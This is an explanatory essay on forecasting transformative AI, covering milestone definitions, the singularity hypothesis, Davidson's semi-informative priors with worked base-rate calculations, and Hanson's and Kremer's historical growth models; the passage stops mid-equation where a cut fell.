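# When Transformative AI Might Arrive: Base Rates, Expert Opinion and the Singularity Hypothesis

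## What is being dated and what the singularity hypothesis claims

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to the industrial revolution's. Researchers have tried since at least the 1960s to predict when machines of roughly that importance will arrive, and recent forecasts range from a few years away to the next century. Forecasters draw on the history of earlier technologies, surveys of experts, mathematical models of research, and measurements of current systems. They disagree partly because they have different views on whether AI will speed up its own development, and by how much.

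The singularity hypothesis is that AI able to improve AI will bring a period of very rapid growth in capability, ending far above human level. The hypothesis concerns the pace of progress and does not by itself imply a date.

### Timelines

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. People usually quote the median, the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving, but the median leaves out much of what the forecaster believes. For example, Eli Lifland forecasts for the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), he gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His median is five years after his tenth percentile but more than fifty years before his ninetieth. This lopsided shape makes sense because the milestone cannot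 arrive in the past, whereas an unforeseen obstacle could delay it for generations.

The tails of a forecast can matter as much as its median. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo gave about a 9% chance that events would turn extreme by the end of 2026, and about a 6% chance that AGI (artificial general intelligence) would still not exist in 2050. A published median may also reflect a good deal of judgement. With Lifland's settings, the group's model gave late 2030, but he moved the date to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

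Some forecasters instead choose a date and estimate the probability that the event will happen by then. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from around 15%. That figure doesn't show whether the remaining 70% or so falls mostly in the 2030s or mostly after 2050.

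Forecasts also come with conditions. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. For anyone who expects such a slowdown, those dates are too early.

### Milestones

The choice of milestone can change a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. HLMI, the milestone in the surveys of the research group AI Impacts, is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

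Several narrower milestones concern AI research itself. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also needs what the group calls research taste, or skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Roughly, a company would rather rely on SARs alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

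AGI is broader. It means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, though forecasters disagree about how skilled that human should be. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, compares AI with a human professional. The AI Futures Project compares it with the top human experts when it plots its own AGI dates, which is a harder test. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

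Transformative AI differs from all of these because its definition refers to effects on the world. An AI system may be able to do a job years before firms reorganise around it. Davidson warned that capabilities could grow explosively while gross domestic product responded little, or late, because of bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy. Researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton make a similar point about technology. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that even generally superhuman systems may not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval take time.

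The table puts the milestones on one time line, twice. The years are invented, to show possible spacing, and are not forecasts.

| Milestone | If AI climbs quickly | If AI climbs slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | early 2031 | early 2031 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | late 2031 | 2034 |
| AGI | early 2032 | 2038 |
| Superintelligence | late 2032 | 2046 |
| Economic transformation | 2037 | 2043 |

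Two people who agree about when the Automated Coder will arrive can therefore be fourteen years apart on superintelligence. Superintelligence could arrive before the economy has had time to absorb AGI if progress is quick, or some time after AGI has transformed the economy if progress is slow. Both columns are plausible on Lifland's numbers of December 2025. He gave a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder and 60% within three years, which leaves 40% for something slower.

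Takeoff speed describes this spacing as how fast AI goes from one level of capability to a much higher one. The levels need stating because writers choose different ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured from human-level AI to superintelligence. Open Philanthropy's report starts much earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and stops at 100%. Davidson chose that range because he thought there was more disagreement about it, and he expected the further step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from an organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses "timelines" for the period up to the superhuman AI researcher and "takeoff" for the period from there to superintelligence. A "three-year takeoff" could therefore mean the three years before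 AGI or the three years after it, depending on the writer.

### The singularity hypothesis

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

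The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, recast this as an argument with explicit premises. He argues that there will be AI of at least human level, soon followed by AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and soon after that by superintelligence. He describes superintelligence as being as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only if no "defeater", such as a disaster or a decision to stop, prevents it.

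Chalmers, one of the best-known defenders of the argument, allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

Chalmers also noted that people use "singularity" loosely, for technological change too rapid to predict, and in a strict mathematical sense, for growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose that human-level AI designers need two years to double their own speed. Working twice as fast, they complete the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so an infinite number of doublings would take place in that time. Physical limits would stop the process long before then. Chalmers therefore used the word for Good's mechanism, in which each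 generation of machines builds a more intelligent one, whether or not growth ever becomes infinite.

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) disputes a more demanding version of the hypothesis. In this version, the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, marking a fundamental break in human history.

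"Accelerating" growth can mean exponential or hyperbolic growth. In exponential growth, the percentage rate stays constant. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take twenty. Most accounts of an intelligence explosion involve hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising and intelligence approaches infinity at a definite date. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

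Chalmers's conclusion could come true without hyperbolic growth, because doubling every two years would produce a thousandfold gain well within his "decades". An objection to hyperbolic growth may therefore not refute the more modest argument. Thorstad sets aside weaker economic claims about AI and growth, which he considers contentious but worth serious attention.

### Helping, automating and accelerating

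Discussions of "recursive self-improvement" often conflate three claims: that AI helps with AI research, that AI can do all of it, and that progress then accelerates by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines each separately.

AI can help improve AI as long as there is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. Most technologies arguably have one. For example, better computer chips run better tools for designing chips, but people don't conclude from this alone that chip performance is about to grow explosively.

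Full automation is a much stronger claim. Cunningham and colleagues count AI research as automatable when AI can make improvements on its own that at least match those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ people at that point because of regulation or slow adoption.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI capabilities progress faster and faster without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power for training. Good inferred an intelligence explosion directly from a machine that can design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the explosion may not come if new ideas grow harder to find or if some part of the feedback loop becomes a bottleneck. A laboratory could in principle replace every researcher with AI and see progress continue at the old rate or slow down. Acceleration could also begin while people still do part of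 the work, because the condition Cunningham and colleagues give for it concerns the strength of the feedback.

Two prominent papers of 2026 define "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it to mean a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of progress into months or less. Suppose automation made research twelve times faster for two years, until a shortage of computing power brought the pace back down. Those two years would contain twenty-four years of progress at the old rate. This would be an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition but not under Cunningham and colleagues'. Chan and colleagues' definition is more useful for dating milestones, because a temporary acceleration can still carry AI past several of them.

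Chan and colleagues focus on an explosion driven by software alone, meaning better algorithms, data and code. A company can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories and construction.

### How a view on takeoff enters a timeline

A belief about self-improvement can change a forecast by three routes.

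- Feedback before the milestone brings the milestone forward. Suppose that ten years of work, at today's pace, separate current systems from a superhuman AI researcher. If AI doubles the pace after five years, the remaining five years of work take two and a half, and the milestone arrives in seven and a half years.
- Feedback after the milestone shortens the gap to the next one. It leaves the date of the superhuman AI researcher alone and moves the date of superintelligence, as in the two columns of the table.
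- The belief changes what today's evidence means, so that people looking at the same graph extend it differently.

The last of these is the least obvious, and Kokotajlo gave a clear example in December 2025. METR tracks the length of task that AI systems can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This "time horizon" had been growing faster since 2024 than before. Theories in which horizons eventually shoot up without limit predict such an uptick a year or two beforehand. But in 2024 AI companies had also begun to use far more computing power for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and they could not keep increasing it at the same rate. If that explains the faster growth, the trend should fall back towards its long-run average.

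Kokotajlo leaned towards the spending explanation, partly because other benchmarks had also sped up, including ones not expected to accelerate under the theory. He still thought the more dramatic reading plausible. The difference matters for forecasts because, with his other settings fixed, replacing the accelerating curve in the AI Futures Project's model with a plain exponential delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

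### Base rates and the two views

Much of the evidence about dates consists of comparisons with the past. A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a class of similar past cases, called the reference class. To predict whether a new railway will open on time, planners can take the outside view and look up how often comparable railways did, or take the inside view and start from particulars such as the project's route, budget and ground conditions. Planners who use only the inside view tend to be too optimistic because they overlook the kinds of trouble that past projects ran into, while those who use only the outside view ignore what they know about their own project.

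The AI Futures Project applies both views to a simple forecast. At the end of 2025, the revenue of the leading AI companies was about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group concedes that this extrapolation looks silly from the outside view, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. It still gives the forecast some weight because, on the inside view, AI might be an exception, since in principle it can do everything.

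Most of the difficulty in estimating a base rate lies in choosing the reference class. Transformative AI belongs with technologies that people expected to reshape the economy, research programmes with an ambitious stated goal, and quantities that have grown at an accelerating rate, and these classes may give different frequencies. The singularity hypothesis makes the choice even harder because humans did the research in nearly every past case. If AI takes over that work, a frequency drawn from those cases may be a poor guide to what follows, though it can still help estimate how long AI will take to reach that point.

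## Base rates from the history of research and technology

The simplest base rate for AGI uses almost no information about AI itself. Researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field, and they have not yet succeeded. Someone who knew only this, and a little about how long other ambitious research has taken, could estimate the chance of success in the next ten years.

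### Laplace's rule of succession

Dividing past successes by past attempts doesn't help, because the answer is zero for anything that has never happened. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace faced a similar problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise and that, before any observations, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. These assumptions lead to his rule of succession, which amounts to adding one success and one failure to the observed counts. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2).

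*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies the rule to AGI that costs no more than a human doing the same work, and treats each calendar year as one trial. Sixty-four trials had failed by the end of 2020, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. The chance that all sixteen trials from 2021 to 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81. The probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore about 20%.

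Davidson thought this was too high. Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance on the first trial, so under the rule the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly, and an estimate that starts too high is still too high after 64 failures. The answer also changes with the length of a trial. With two-year trials, the chance of success in the first ten years falls to 83%, and with one-month trials it rises to 99%, because the first trial gets a 50% chance whatever its length.

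### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept the idea of repeated trials with an unknown chance of success, but made four of Laplace's choices adjustable.

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, judged before anyone has seen a failure. Laplace's value is 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes controls how firmly the forecaster holds that first judgement. Laplace's value is 1, his imaginary success. A higher number means that failures change the estimate less.
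- The regime start-time is the date from which failures count as evidence. Davidson mainly used 1956.
- The trial definition is the amount of effort that counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year or a given increase in research.

If the probability of success on the first trial is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the probability of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). For a first-trial probability of 1/100, fifty failures reduce the estimate to 1/105 with ten virtual successes and to 1/150 with one. With a tenth of a virtual success, they reduce it to 1/600, which Davidson considered an overreaction because fifty failures are not very surprising when each trial had a 1% chance of success. He preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

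One virtual success also makes the first-trial probability easy to interpret, because a probability of 1/N then implies a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. Someone who chooses 1/300 is saying that, in 1956, AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years.

A prior is the probability a person starts from before considering further evidence. Davidson called his priors "semi-informative" because he chose the inputs using common sense and a few historical comparisons, but left out everything about how AI works or what it can do.

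### The reference classes behind the first-trial probability

The first-trial probability affects the result more than any other input. Davidson estimated it using four reference classes, treating each calendar year as one trial.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
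| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Davidson listed eleven historical achievements in ambitious technology, which took a median of 75 years to complete. The list contains only successes, so it makes research look easier than it is. He tried to correct for this in his cautious estimate, which gives a field a 25% chance of reaching its goal within a century.

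The technologies under development in 2020 provide a check on the method. Several fields were trying to build something transformative, and if each had a high annual chance of succeeding, we should expect an implausible number of breakthroughs in the following decade. The third class quantifies a common objection, that AGI would be too momentous to be realistic. Davidson assumed that history contained two developments of comparable importance, and argued that AGI must be less likely in a given year than a transformative development of any kind.

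Mathematical conjectures provide the best data on base rates but have the weakest connection to AGI. A study of how long conjectures stayed open found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year.

Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. With one virtual success and a start in 1956, the central value gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. The ends of the range give 1.5% and 8.9%. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide from a research organisation that studies AI trends, gives the first-trial probability itself as 4%, which is a slip.)

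Researchers' long failure to build AGI barely lowers the estimate of someone who already expected it to take many centuries. Someone who began at 1/1000 had moved only to 1/1064 by 2020. If they argue that AGI must be remote because researchers have failed for so long, they need to defend their initial expectation, which accounts for almost all of their low estimate. The failures do count heavily against high initial estimates, which is why even Laplace's 50% leads to no more than 20% by 2036.

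### Counting research and computing power

A calendar year is a poor measure of effort when a field is growing, so Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years ever spent on AI. To set the first-trial probability, he assumed that a field growing at a typical rate should get the same forecast as it did with calendar-year trials, and that a faster-growing field should get more trials per year. He used 4.3% as the typical rate, which was the average annual growth in the effective number of American researchers between 1930 and 2014. He used 11% for AI, based on twenty years of growth in peer-reviewed papers.

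AI therefore accumulates trials about two and a half times as fast as a typical field, which raises the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. If typical fields grow at 8.6% a year, the same calculation gives only 5.1%.

The third definition is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI training run so far. To convert between computing power and research, Davidson used a study by the AI company OpenAI. It found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given level of image recognition by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. He estimated that total research on AI had roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power.

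He then had to forecast spending. The largest training run he knew of in 2020, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. He put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 7% if the largest run that year cost $100 million, and about 13% if it cost $100 billion. Davidson also tried assumptions based on biology, such as that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving once a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years. He did not take such comparisons literally, but they gave somewhat higher figures and brought his central estimate for this definition to 15%.

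| Trial definition | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 25% |

The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036. For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each definition an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then updated the weights on the absence of AGI by 2020, which reduced the influence of definitions that had made earlier AGI more likely. The result was about 8% by 2036 (1% to 18% with other inputs he found plausible) and about 20% by 2100 (5% to 35%). Epoch AI reads his central curve as reaching 10% around 2044 and 50% only after 2100.

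### What happens if research speeds up

A belief in self-improving AI can change a base rate through the definition of a trial. Suppose seventy yearly trials have failed, the first-trial probability is 1/300 and there is one virtual success. The chance of success next year is then 1/370. The chance that the next ten yearly trials all fail is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379, which reduces to 369/379. The probability of AGI within ten years is therefore 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%.

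Now suppose a trial is a year's research at today's pace, and AI systems short of AGI help to double that pace every year. The coming year contains one trial, the next year two, then four, and so on up to 512 in the tenth year, for a total of 1,023. The probability of AGI within ten years becomes 1 − 369/1392, or about 73%.

The numbers are illustrative, and a pace that doubles every year for ten years is an extreme assumption. But both calculations use the same history of failure and the same first-trial probability. Two people who agree completely about the historical record can therefore differ by seventy percentage points solely because they expect different amounts of research in the next ten years. The singularity hypothesis affects the forecast through this expectation.

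The example also relies on a kind of trial that Davidson rejected. He measured research in percentage increases because he did not know even roughly how much AGI would require. If every additional researcher-year has the same chance of producing AGI, nearly all the probability falls within one or two orders of magnitude of total effort. When research is growing exponentially, most of the probability then falls within about twenty years, which Davidson thought far too confident. Percentage increases also fit a standard economic equation for research, in which equal proportional increases in effort bring equal proportional improvements in technology.

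His definition considerably weakens the effect of acceleration. If a field has grown at 11% a year for decades, all its research to date equals about ten years of work at its current pace. Another 1,023 years' worth multiplies that total roughly a hundredfold, equivalent to about 110 years of growth at the typical 4.3%. By the same measure, the past seventy years contain about 173 typical years. The chance of AGI within ten years is then 1 − 472/582, or about 19%, compared with 5% if research keeps growing at 11%.

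| Chance of AGI within ten years | No acceleration | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Each year's worth of research is one trial | 2.6% | 73% |
| Each 4.3% increase in total research is one trial | 5% | 19% |

Acceleration matters under both definitions, but a forecaster who expects it must also decide whether to count a thousand more years' worth of research as a thousand more chances or only about a hundred. Davidson's argument for using percentages seems right if the forecaster has no idea how much work remains. It is less persuasive if they have good reason to think that AGI is close, because a fixed amount of extra research might then be enough.

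Davidson's forecasts did not include this kind of acceleration. For his estimates up to 2100, he assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow at 11% a year until 2036 and at 4% afterwards. He also held spending on the largest training run constant after 2036, while letting computing power become cheaper. The 20% figure for 2100 therefore assumes that AI never adds much to the research workforce. Anyone who expects AI to do so before AGI arrives has reason to start from a higher figure.

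### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a copy of Epoch AI's guide posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that there is no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on the success of all later trials. This is a reasonable objection to treating research as a series of coin tosses, since researchers at Dartmouth did not complete one failed attempt at AGI in 1956 and then start a fresh one in 1957.

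Davidson agreed that the picture was unrealistic but argued that little depended on it. A forecaster can choose the chance of success over a long period and work backwards to the first-trial probability. A first-trial probability of 1/300, for example, is equivalent to a 25% chance within the first century of effort, a judgement that makes sense without reference to trials. Once the forecaster has set that chance, the length of a trial no longer matters, because shorter trials each get a smaller probability. Davidson's calculations used trials so short that shortening them further did not change the results.

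This deals with the problem of meaning, but the 25% still rests on weak historical comparisons. Davidson suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, to see whether it would have given sensible probabilities. He left that test for future work, so readers can't tell from his report how well calibrated the method is.

The assumption of constant odds is another problem, because research builds on earlier research and AGI was surely less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson therefore tried a version in which AGI requires several separate, uncertain achievements. If the chance of success in the first century stays at 25%, requiring two achievements raises the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. The estimate rises because this version moves probability out of the early years, when success was nearly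 impossible, and into later ones.

A sceptic can get a much lower estimate by assuming that three separate achievements were all still missing in 2020, after 64 years of work on each. Even with Laplace's generous starting chance of 50%, the chance of completing all three by 2036 is only about 0.8%. The calculation treats the achievements as entirely independent, so having already solved 997 of a thousand problems would not raise the estimated chance of solving the last three. That is hard to believe in a field where one general method often solves many problems. Still, the result shows how much Davidson's estimate depends on staying neutral about what remains to be done.

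### 1956 or the deep-learning era?

The case for a later start date is that early failures may be weak evidence about the present. Davidson considered starting in 2000, roughly when a computer comparable in power to a human brain first became affordable, at about $1 billion. If AGI needs that much power, the failures of the 1960s were inevitable and are no evidence of how difficult the problem is now. One could make a similar argument for 2012, around when deep learning, the training of large neural networks, began to dominate the field.

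The choice of start year matters little if the first-trial probability is low. At 1/300 with yearly trials, moving the start from 1956 to 2012 raises the chance of AGI in the ten years starting in 2026 from 2.6% to 3.1%. At 1/50, the same change raises it from about 8% to 14%. Davidson found the largest effects when he combined a late start with optimistic assumptions about research growth. Under those assumptions, a start in 2000 raised his high estimate of the chance of AGI, with trials measured in researcher-years, from 15% to 25%.

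Someone who restarts the clock in 2012 should also reconsider the first-trial probability. Davidson's 1/300 is meant for a field with an ambitious goal and no known route to it. A forecaster who believes deep learning is the right route should probably choose a higher number, which will raise the forecast more than the later date does. But that choice depends on a judgement about AI methods, which Davidson set out to avoid. Choosing the start date after seeing which approach succeeded also risks hindsight bias.

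The count could also start earlier, since people have tried to save themselves labour since ancient times. If every year since 5000 BC counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 0.2%. But technology moved much more slowly in antiquity, so an ancient year should count for less than a modern one. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the millennia before 1956 amounted to between about 140 and 220 modern years, and the central estimate fell only from 4.2% to about 3%.

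### Gott's and Lindy's rules

Some related estimates don't require a first-trial probability. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott argued that if we come upon something at a random moment in its life, we are as likely to be in the first half of that life as in the second, so it has an even chance of lasting at least as long again. The "Lindy effect" is a similar rule of thumb for things that don't wear out, such as books: the longer they have lasted, the longer we can expect them to last.

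Gott's rule gives the search for AGI a 50% chance of succeeding within another seventy years, by 2096, and a 12.5% chance (10/80) of succeeding within ten. Each year of failure adds a year to the median wait, so the median date becomes two years later.

The ten-year figure almost matches the 12.3% that Laplace's rule gives after seventy failures. The two methods are closely related because, as the trials in Laplace's rule get shorter, the result approaches a Pareto distribution, a kind of power law, with Gott's property that the expected wait is proportional to the time already spent.

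Davidson's criticism of Laplace therefore applies here too. He gives the example of someone who learns that a building has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for one more. The guess is absurd because most buildings last much longer than a month, and the person knew that before construction began. Likewise, one year of failed research is no reason to expect success in the next. A first-trial probability of 1/300 accounts for this background knowledge. It has the same effect as 299 additional years of failure, and it moves the even-odds point for yearly trials from 70 years away to 369.

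Davidson accepted the rule for projects that have already taken far longer than anyone expected, because the length of the delay is then the best evidence. AGI would fit that description for anyone who agreed with the most optimistic pioneers, but someone who thought in 1956 that it might well take three centuries has no such reason to rely on the rule.

Gott's rule also depends on the starting year. Counting from 2012 gives a 42% chance of AGI within ten years, while counting from 1956 gives 12.5%. The rule also assumes that we are asking at a random moment in the wait for AGI, but many more people ask about AGI now than in 1960. If their number kept growing exponentially until AGI arrived, about half of all the people who ever asked would do so during the last doubling, so a typical person asking should expect AGI soon. But this argument assumes that interest will keep growing until AGI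 arrives, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Both versions deserve little weight compared with evidence about research itself.

### Reading a 2021 prior in 2026

Davidson asked readers to imagine a person who went into isolation in 1956. Each year the person learns how much time, research and computing power has gone into AI, and whether AGI exists, but nothing else. Davidson thought that in 2021 this person should have put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8%. The estimate was not a complete forecast, and rapid progress since then doesn't refute it, because the person would not have heard about that progress.

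Learning only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025 lowers the estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Much of the drop comes from having fewer years left. But quoting 4.6% as the probability of AGI by 2036 would be a mistake, because the figure leaves out everything AI systems have learned to do since 1956.

In 2021, considering what AI systems could do would have lowered the near-term estimate. Davidson noted that AI was nowhere near being able to run a company or do scientific research, and that his method, which ignored this, made AGI look too likely in the next few years. By 2026, the same kind of evidence raises the estimate. Redwood Research reports that AI can often complete very large software tasks when the results are easy to check, and it puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at nearly 30%. That milestone is narrower than AGI, but the difference in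 definitions doesn't easily explain the large gap between this figure and Davidson's, most of which comes from considering what current systems can do.

Davidson also described when a prior of this kind stops being useful, such as when Apple has announced the date of the next iPhone, or when the number of transistors on a chip has followed a steady trend for decades. METR's time horizons are a partial equivalent for AI. They provide a rate of progress, which the isolated person lacks, but do not show what fraction of the distance to AGI remains.

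The prior can still show how strong the newer evidence has to be. A 5% chance of AGI by 2036 means odds of 1 to 19. Suppose, for illustration, that the progress of 2025 and 2026 was ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 10 to 19, or about 34%. Reaching 50% would take a factor of 19. The factor would have to be 99 for someone who starts from 1%, and less than five for someone who starts from 18%. Anyone who now gives AGI by 2036 a probability above one half should be able to say roughly which observations justify the factor they need.

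The inputs also need updating. Davidson's central forecast assumed that the largest training run of 2036 would cost $1 billion. If companies spend that much sooner, the trials happen sooner too. His count of researcher-years includes only people. Once AI systems do a substantial share of the research, the count has to include their work, which requires estimating how much a year of AI research is worth compared with a year of human research.

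## Base rates for sudden acceleration

Nobody has yet built a machine that takes over the research needed to improve it, so there are no past cases of the singularity hypothesis to count. Most forecasters instead look for looser comparisons in the history of the world economy, where growth has sped up enormously at least twice, after the invention of farming and during the industrial revolution. *A note on historical economic growth*, from the blog Cold Takes, points out that this could be one continuous acceleration, or that a fundamentally new kind of growth could have emerged. Forecasters can extrapolate a continuous acceleration to a date, but they can use a record of separate changes only to estimate how often such changes happen.

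### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) divided history into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubled at a steady rate. He fitted them to 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, going back to two million BC. His preferred version, revised in 2000, has three modes.

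| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

The date for industry looks odd because Hanson let neighbouring modes overlap. In his model, farming replaced hunting quickly, but industry has been replacing farming very gradually. The economy he observed was doubling about every 15 years, and he thought it was partway towards doubling every 6.3 years.

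The economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If another growth mode brought a similar speedup, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. To estimate when this might happen, Hanson assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. Industry has already produced more doublings than hunting or farming did, so this assumption implies dates that have passed, 1976 and 1996. He got later dates by treating the growth of animal brains before humans as an extra mode (2072) or by counting the doublings differently (2067, 2075 and 2120). He concluded that a dramatic change is likely within a century if the pattern holds.

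The predicted speed depends heavily on how many growth modes history is divided into. Hanson also fitted a four-mode version, which had an average error of 1.8%, against 1.7% for the three-mode version. The four-mode version splits the industrial revolution into a mode that doubled every 58 years from about 1730 and one that doubled every 15 years from about 1903. Some of the steps between modes are then much smaller, and the next doubling time could be anywhere from eighteen days to four years. Hanson's estimates also changed over time. In June 1998, he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years (Hanson 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*). By December 2000, he was writing of days, though he added that the record only "weakly suggests" this (Hanson 2000, a later version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*). Econlib (2004), an economics website, quotes him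 giving a doubling time of seven to sixteen days and a date for the change within about seventy years.

Hanson tested both versions on data up to 1900. The four-mode version predicted that world product would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the arrival of industry forty years too late. He concluded the method was better at estimating growth rates than dates.

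The preferred version's equation implies that world product should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but later estimates show that it only doubled. Part of the gap may come from the data, since Hanson used a series that makes an extra allowance for better and more varied products. Even so, the economy shows no sign of moving towards a doubling time of six years.

### Kremer and hyperbolic growth

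In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer proposed a feedback that would make growth accelerate continuously. For most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer people, because populations grew until they reached the limit their technology could support. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so more people meant more inventions, and an invention takes the same work to make however many people use it. Doubling the population would then double the rate at which technology improves, and so double the rate at which population grows.

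His data on world population fit this roughly.

| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth over the following period |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Between 10,000 BC and 1960, population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold.

Kremer also looked at regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. If larger populations invent more, the largest regions should have been the most advanced when contact resumed around 1500. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. With only four cases, this is modest support, since the two orders would match by luck 1 time in 24. The numbers fit less well than the ranking. When Kremer set his equation to match the Old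 World, it predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, but he estimated the actual density at 0.36.

The general equation for this kind of growth is

growth rate of y = s × y^B

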